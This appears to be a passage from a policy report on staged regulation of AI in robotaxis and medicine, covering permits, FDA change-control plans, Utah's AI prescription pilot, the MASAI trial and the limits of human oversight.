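Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, also faced a narrow restriction before it lost its permits. On August 10, 2023, the utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. But eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

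On October 2, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) cites the case as a sign of how quickly one incident can derail a robotaxi business.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, before the dragging began. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor connection, and had relied on it to show the dragging rather than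 mentioning it themselves. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Cruise could repair the fault involved in the dragging, and it recalled 950 cars to do so. If that had been the only problem, the DMV might have considered a smaller fleet or a safety driver in each car. But a regulator that restricts a system to certain roads or hours relies on the company's data to decide where the danger lies and when it has passed. If it can't trust the data, it has no sound basis for either decision, and suspending the whole permit is the safer course. The DMV's published reasons for the Waymo order concern how the cars drive and include no comparable accusation.

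### Britain: decide who answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 emphasizes legal responsibility more than test mileage. The government can authorize a self-driving vehicle only if a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing.

A person who sits in the car while it drives itself becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, so if the car runs a red light, the regulator pursues the company. But users remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and they must take over when the car gives them proper warning. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties for the vehicle instead.

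The Act also sets a clearer safety standard than California's rules do. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is close to the sober-driver standard, which is harder to meet and to measure than the benchmark in Waymo's published comparisons.

Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a problem, or change, suspend or withdraw its authorization. The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. Under a law like this, a dispute such as the one over Cruise's video could lead to prosecution as well as suspension.

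Britain is also introducing the law itself in stages. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, before the rest of the system takes effect in the second half of 2027. The pilots use a separate permit scheme for passenger services. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, so local government has a veto that it lacks under California's DMV rules. Officials can learn from early pilots before they settle the detailed requirements, but the first companies have to invest without knowing exactly what those will be.

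### China: widen city by city

In China, national ministries set the general framework, while cities decide which companies may run robotaxis, which streets they may use and who may be aboard. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing issued the country's first permits for paid rides without a driver in the car. Each city allowed the technology company Baidu to run five cars, in daytime only, within an area of 13 square kilometers in Wuhan and 30 in Chongqing. By 2024, Baidu's area in Wuhan had grown to more than 3,000 square kilometers.

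Beijing removed the safety driver in smaller steps than California does. In 2022 it let companies move the safety operator from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, and in 2023 it let them test with nobody in the car. An operator in the passenger seat can still intervene but has fewer controls within reach, so companies can test how well the car drives with less human help. The city's regulation on autonomous vehicles took effect in April 2025.

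National officials have been similarly cautious with cars for private buyers. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two models with Level 3 automation, each for a particular city, type of road and top speed. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. The Changan model could drive itself at up to 50 kilometers per hour in congested traffic in Chongqing, and the Arcfox model at up to 80 kilometers per hour on specified expressways in Beijing.

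City permits let officials adapt the steps to local traffic, and a mistake in one city doesn't have to spread to others. They also give cities a reason to move quickly, because a mayor who wants the industry's jobs may not want to be stricter than the next city. Outsiders can see how fast the service areas grew, but they can't easily check whether the safety record justified that growth, because Chinese operators publish far less about their crashes per mile than Waymo does.

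## How is medical AI admitted in steps?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device for an intended use, meaning a stated purpose and usually stated patients, users and equipment. Device makers therefore have less freedom than robotaxi companies in California, which can replace their driving software without applying for a new permit. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. The authorization covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and photographs from one model of camera.

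A maker that significantly changes its device generally has to submit it for review again. This rule suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. But an AI developer may want to retrain a model every few months, as new data arrive or hospitals buy new scanners, and retraining can change the output for any patient, including patients the old version served well. As with robotaxis, fully reviewing every version would delay fixes, while skipping review would leave the approval out of date.

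### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application, and the FDA authorizes the device and a set of future changes together. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, gives the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their impact. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that these plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

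Suppose the maker of a retinal program wants it to accept photographs from a second camera. The maker's plan would name the camera, describe how new images will be collected, and set a pass mark, such as detecting at least 87% of diseased eyes in patients whose images were not used in training. Under the plan, the maker can release the new version without going back to the FDA only if it passes.

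The plan cannot cover a new intended use, so the same maker could not use it to start detecting glaucoma. The maker would also usually need the FDA's agreement to change the plan itself. The agency wants specific changes that a maker can test, so a promise to "improve the model as data arrive" would be too vague. Replacing the whole model with a general-purpose chatbot would also be hard to cover in a plan, because nobody could list in advance what might change.

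The FDA does not check each update, so the plan has to guard against bad versions that pass by luck. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing a test, a maker that tries 20 bad versions has about a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Requiring fresh test patients for each attempt doesn't remove this problem, so the plan also has to limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after each failure.

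### Software that advises clinicians, and software that replaces them

Some medical software never needs FDA approval. Since 2016, federal law has excluded from device rules certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, if the programs don't analyze medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that offers a single recommendation as a device. In January 2026, the agency said it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

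These conditions concern what software does and who uses it, so they apply to generative AI as they do to older programs. The exclusion relies on clinicians to catch bad recommendations, which they are less likely to do when they are busy or have come to trust the software.

Doctronic, a US company, uses a generative AI system to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. Federal law would seem to give the FDA authority over the system, because it is meant to act without a clinician. However, the agency has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and that its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah's contract with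 the company therefore largely takes the place of a device approval.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's AI office can adjust how a state rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

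A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or prescription label. The program checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The contract lists 192 drugs and combinations, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamin E. It excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs. Independent pharmacists and state regulators reviewed the list, according to HLTH (2026). Drugs with little potential for abuse can still be dangerous. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can trigger fatal rhythms in people who have had a heart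 attack.

Human review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of a 10% sample of decisions, but the contract requires review of every decision.

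With 192 entries on the list, 250 patients average about 1.3 per entry, so physicians could finish the first phase without seeing a flecainide renewal. If the program made no dangerous errors with 250 patients, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 1 in 83 under the 3/*n* rule. After 1,250 patients without one, the upper bound would be about 1 in 400, a rate that would still affect many patients if a whole state used the service.

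The contract lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the program, but doesn't specify the results required to start the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the company must show "consistent safety" before the second phase can begin, but officials will have to decide what that means. They also have a deadline, because the permission lasts 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and over two months had passed before the service opened.

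Patients keep their ordinary right to sue. The contract makes Doctronic responsible for running and monitoring the system and for any claims against the AI office and the licensing division. The state agrees not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. The contract calls for adequate "financial resources" but specifies no insurance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's own terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the state's medical board, listed changes to those terms "to clarify liability".

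### What the first results show

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a physician.

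A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because no one rechecked the renewals that the first physician had accepted. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about fainting spells, both it and the reviewer might approve a drug that was causing them.

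A better check would compare the AI's account with the patient's medical record. In May, the AI office examined whether to require access to those records, and the slides list "improved" requirements for them. According to the slides, the state has also started an independent evaluation, which critics had said was missing in March, and has removed one drug from the list.

The office's status report, about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

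The sharpest opposition came from the state's own medical board. In a letter dated April 20, 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and they argued that each renewal requires a clinical reassessment. Officials refused the next day because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason in the first phase, but it would not apply to the later ones. The board is only advisory, though the office has since set up a joint working group with it. In July the pilot was still in its first phase, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

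Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The contract has no equivalent of the FDA's change plan. It provides for regular updates to the AI but doesn't require the patient count to restart after a major update, so the program that reaches the third phase may differ a good deal from the one physicians checked in the first.

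Utah has extended the model from renewals to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions first and a physician reviews them daily. The drugs are much less dangerous than some on Doctronic's list, so the smaller number of patients at each stage is easier to defend. Legal scholar Sara Gerke told the publication that a state can waive only its own laws, which leaves open whether the app needs the FDA's permission.

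### What regulatory sandboxes offer

Utah's pilots are regulatory sandboxes in the full sense, because the state suspends rules that would otherwise forbid the service. Other sandboxes offer companies less. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened its AI Airlock in 2024 and chose five technologies for the pilot that December. One of them used generative AI to help write the conclusions of radiology reports. Participants work with officials on a regulatory problem, such as how to detect false statements in generated text, and can test their methods under supervision. They do not receive approval by taking part, so ordinary device law still protects patients.

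Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A company agrees on a testing plan with the supervising authority, which can stop the tests if it finds a significant risk that the company can't reduce. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any harm to others. At the end, it receives a report that it can use as evidence when it seeks approval.

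Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs real-world tests outside a regulatory sandbox. The company needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved, who can withdraw at any time. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. As passed in 2024, the article covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts emergency patients. It leaves trials of most diagnostic devices to medical device law.

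There is little evidence that sandboxes lead to better decisions about safety. The best-known measurement comes from finance, where Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms entering the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital than similar firms that had not entered. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention, but the finding doesn't show whether customers were safer. The Airlock's pilot produced lessons for people who write rules but did not measure patients' health. Utah's contract requires monthly data but no comparison group, so even a good record won't show whether patients do better than with ordinary renewals.

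### Evidence before wide use: the MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial in breast cancer screening, compared AI-supported screening with standard screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned almost 106,000 women at four sites to one of the two. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

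The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. They published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
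| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with 44% fewer readings. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

The interval cancers matter because a program can find more tumors at screening and still miss dangerous ones. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. That was enough to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, as the researchers had set out to do, but not that AI reduces interval cancers.

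It is also unclear how much the extra detection helped. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were confined to the milk ducts, and some cancers of that kind would never cause harm. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

MASAI gives policymakers strong evidence about one way of using one program, but it does not show that AI can read mammograms alone. The saving would not carry over to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each image. The trial took almost five years from the first screening to the final result, and a developer may have replaced its software several times by then. A change plan could help by requiring each new version to match the tested one on stored mammograms with known outcomes.

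### When the follow-up never comes

Regulators are rarely willing to wait five years for every product, so they often admit one on early evidence and ask for the rest later. This approach has the longest record in drugs. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, but must then confirm that patients live longer or better.

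Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, some on weaker evidence. Ten were off the market, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

Withdrawal can be slow even when the follow-up study has a clear result. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the agency's proposal to withdraw the drug, and it stayed on the market until April 2023.

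In a 2025 study of 950 AI medical devices authorized by the FDA, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and devices without published clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

Recalls depend on somebody noticing a fault. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a missed diagnosis often looks like the ordinary course of a disease. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It took an outside team with access to the full records to find its faults. Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the program at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021 and found that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

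By then, a clinic may have reorganized its work around the tool. If a screening service adopted MASAI's method and cut its staff to match, returning to double reading would mean about 79% more readings. The service could not quickly hire and train more radiologists, and those who remained might be out of practice. A regulator that wanted the software withdrawn would have to weigh its faults against a backlog of unread mammograms.

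The 2022 law that created change control plans also lets the FDA require a drug's confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval. Regulators could set the same condition for AI, and ask clinics to keep enough staff to work without the AI until the trial's results are out. An end date adds pressure on the company. For example, Nolla Health's acne pilot ends on October 5, 2027, and the company will need Utah's permission to continue it.

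## Does requiring human oversight make deployment safer?

Utah's physicians and Sweden's radiologists are meant to catch an AI's mistakes before they harm patients. Human oversight makes a system safer only if the people doing it prevent more harm than they cause. They miss errors because the machine is usually right, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right, so requiring oversight can leave patients or passengers worse off.

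### Approval, monitoring and command

An oversight rule can give a person any of three roles: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*).

| Job | What the person does | Example | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (in the loop) | Accepts or rejects each output before it takes effect | A physician signs each renewal that an AI recommends | Signing becomes a habit |
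| Monitoring (on the loop) | Watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong | A safety driver sits in a test car | Attention drifts, and there may be little time to act |
| Command (in command) | Decides whether, where and for what to use the system | A hospital's medical director can withdraw a program | Individual mistakes are hard to see from a distance |

A human oversight rule leaves gaps if it provides only for someone to correct individual errors or only for someone to withdraw the whole system. A safety driver can brake but cannot ground the fleet, and a medical director who can withdraw a program will not see a misread scan the night it happens.

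### What two laws require

The current text of *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the person in charge to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. Providers must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting.

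The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that focusing on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must check in an hour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses a practical problem with enforcement. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether people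 resist wrong advice.

Health insurers use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under the law in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. California already required a clinician to make these decisions before it added the provision on AI, as a California Assembly analysis of the bill shows.

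The law appears to let software approve care. That makes sense, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive a patient of treatment, as a wrong denial can. The law also sets deadlines, normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for the clinician's review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help them reject more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, formally making each decision but spending an average of 1.2 seconds on it. Cigna replied that the patients had already received the care.

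### When an overseer adds errors

Suppose an AI system errs in 1% of cases, and its overseer catches half of these errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors, and the overseer corrects 50 of them. The overseer also wrongly overrides 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so about two-thirds of the overrides are mistakes. This leaves 149 errors, a rate of 1.49%, compared with 1% for the AI alone.

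More generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Oversight reduces errors when this is less than *e*, which is true when

*w* < *ec* / (1 − *e*)

In the example, the limit is 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.5%. The limit falls as the AI improves. If the AI errs only once in 1,000 cases and the overseer still catches half of its errors, oversight reduces total errors only if the overseer spoils fewer than about one in 2,000 correct outputs.

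The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. The overseer in the example is still worth having if an uncaught error does more than about twice as much harm as a wrongful override. In cancer screening it probably does, because an unnecessary second test is much less harmful than a missed tumor. This is less clear on a freeway, where a safety driver who brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash.

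### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

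In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, adding people to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

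These experiments predate today's systems, and they mostly measured average performance, while a safety regulator may care more about a few catastrophic errors. The pattern still poses a problem for oversight rules, because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023.

Automation bias explains part of the loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

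General training in AI doesn't seem to prevent this. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

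*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate when given incorrect AI recommendations than when unaided. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong answers. Looking things up may not help either, since participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) who researched questions online became more confident in an AI's answers, even the incorrect ones.

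A recent cardiology trial had a better result. General cardiologists assessed patients with and without AMIE, a medical language model from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They usually spotted these, and they made fewer errors with the model than without it. One hallucination described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention, so a cardiologist with the report could check it. Because the trial did not test AMIE alone, it does not show how much the cardiologists' oversight improved safety.

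### Do overseers keep their skills?

An overseer has to stay good enough at the work to know when the AI is wrong. In colonoscopy, AI software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network reports an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for that six-point drop. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in patients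 or workload may account for some of the decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and in 27.2% after they gave it up. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, but afterwards it was not significantly higher than before they had it.

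Timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but temporary. The Polish conditions are more relevant to oversight, because an overseer typically works with the AI every day and needs the unaided skill when the AI fails. Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

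### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

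The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the driver take control. If braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Vasquez was the last safeguard, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which investigators concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

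The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining person had to watch the road and record events on a tablet. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

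Such inattention is predictable. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so overseers tend to become less watchful as a system improves. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted the driver and informed a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on, which made the car less dependent on human attention. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers before testing.

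### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

Two years before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had called this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over the system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that in both cases people focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems that had confused them.

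The Tempe crash only partly fits her argument, because Vasquez broke a clear rule against using a phone. But Uber's managers had chosen to rely on one person's attention during hours of monotonous driving, despite evidence that it was unreliable. The company had caught 18 other drivers breaking the phone rule in the year before the crash. If only the driver is blamed, a company has less reason to change the design.

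In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and argued that such policies make flawed systems seem more legitimate than they are. A legislature that would never let software decide alone may accept it once an official has to sign the result, even if the official almost never disagrees.

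Green would put more of the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both before the agency went ahead. In the terms used above, he wants much more care at the level of command, because approval and monitoring are too weak to make up for a bad decision there.

### When oversight can work

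Green's and Elish's arguments are strongest against oversight that is mainly nominal. The cardiologists who checked AMIE did useful work, and they had time to think, whereas Vasquez had a few seconds after a long stretch in which nothing happened.

They also had information that did not come from the AI. A radiologist can look at the mammogram as well as the software's score, whereas Doctronic's reviewers in Utah see only what the AI has gathered. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer would make them more independent, but it would save less labor. Checking only the final result may not be enough for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise the work while it is under way.

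Training probably has to cover the particular system's failures, since general AI training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could use the same method to measure *c*, the share of errors that its staff catch, without waiting for real errors to accumulate. Measuring *w*, the share of correct outputs that staff wrongly override, is easier because correct outputs are plentiful. If an overseer reviews 600 correct outputs and wrongly overrides none, the 3/*n* rule puts *w* below 0.5% with 95% confidence.

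Workload and authority depend on the employer. Kandikatla and Radeljić stress that overseers need the independence to challenge an AI's output. A nurse whose manager tracks how often she overrides the software and asks her to explain each override will soon override it less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job that somebody has to design, like any other. A regulator could therefore ask for staffing plans and measured values of *c* and *w*, rather than a statement that a human is in the loop.

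### How many cars can one person support?

Driverless cars still rely on people in remote centers. A remote driver steers the car, while a remote assistant only provides information or suggests a path and the car drives itself. Remote assistance works better than remote driving over a slow connection because the car can stop and wait for a response.

In 2023, Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. In its 2023 guidelines, China's transport ministry calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis.

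The ratio of cars to assistants is of little use without the number and length of the requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that each car requests help once an hour and each request takes one minute. A fleet of 2,800 cars then makes about 47 requests a minute. A pool of 70 assistants can handle 70 a minute, so cars rarely have to wait. But if every car starts requesting help twice as often, the fleet makes about 93 requests a minute, and more than 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes.

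On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from a human assistant. The company said the surge of requests created a backlog, and stopped cars added to the congestion. A regulator should therefore ask how a company would staff for peak demand and what its cars do if nobody answers.

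Remote assistants can also overrule a car's correct decision. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. Assistants who only respond to requests can't help when a car doesn't detect a problem, and a car that misreads a closed work zone as an open lane may never request help.

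### What oversight costs, and when to relax it

If a professional needs two minutes to check each output, the 10,000 cases in the earlier example take about 333 hours. Review can also delay urgent treatment. Checking only the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong reduces both review time and delays.

Suppose the AI can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 80 of its 100 errors. If the same overseer checks only those cases, they catch 40 errors and introduce errors into about nine correct outputs. That leaves about 69 errors, fewer than the 100 the AI makes alone and less than half as many as with full review. It also takes a tenth of the labor of full review. The result depends on how well the AI identifies its doubtful cases, which can vary even between systems of similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed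 by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

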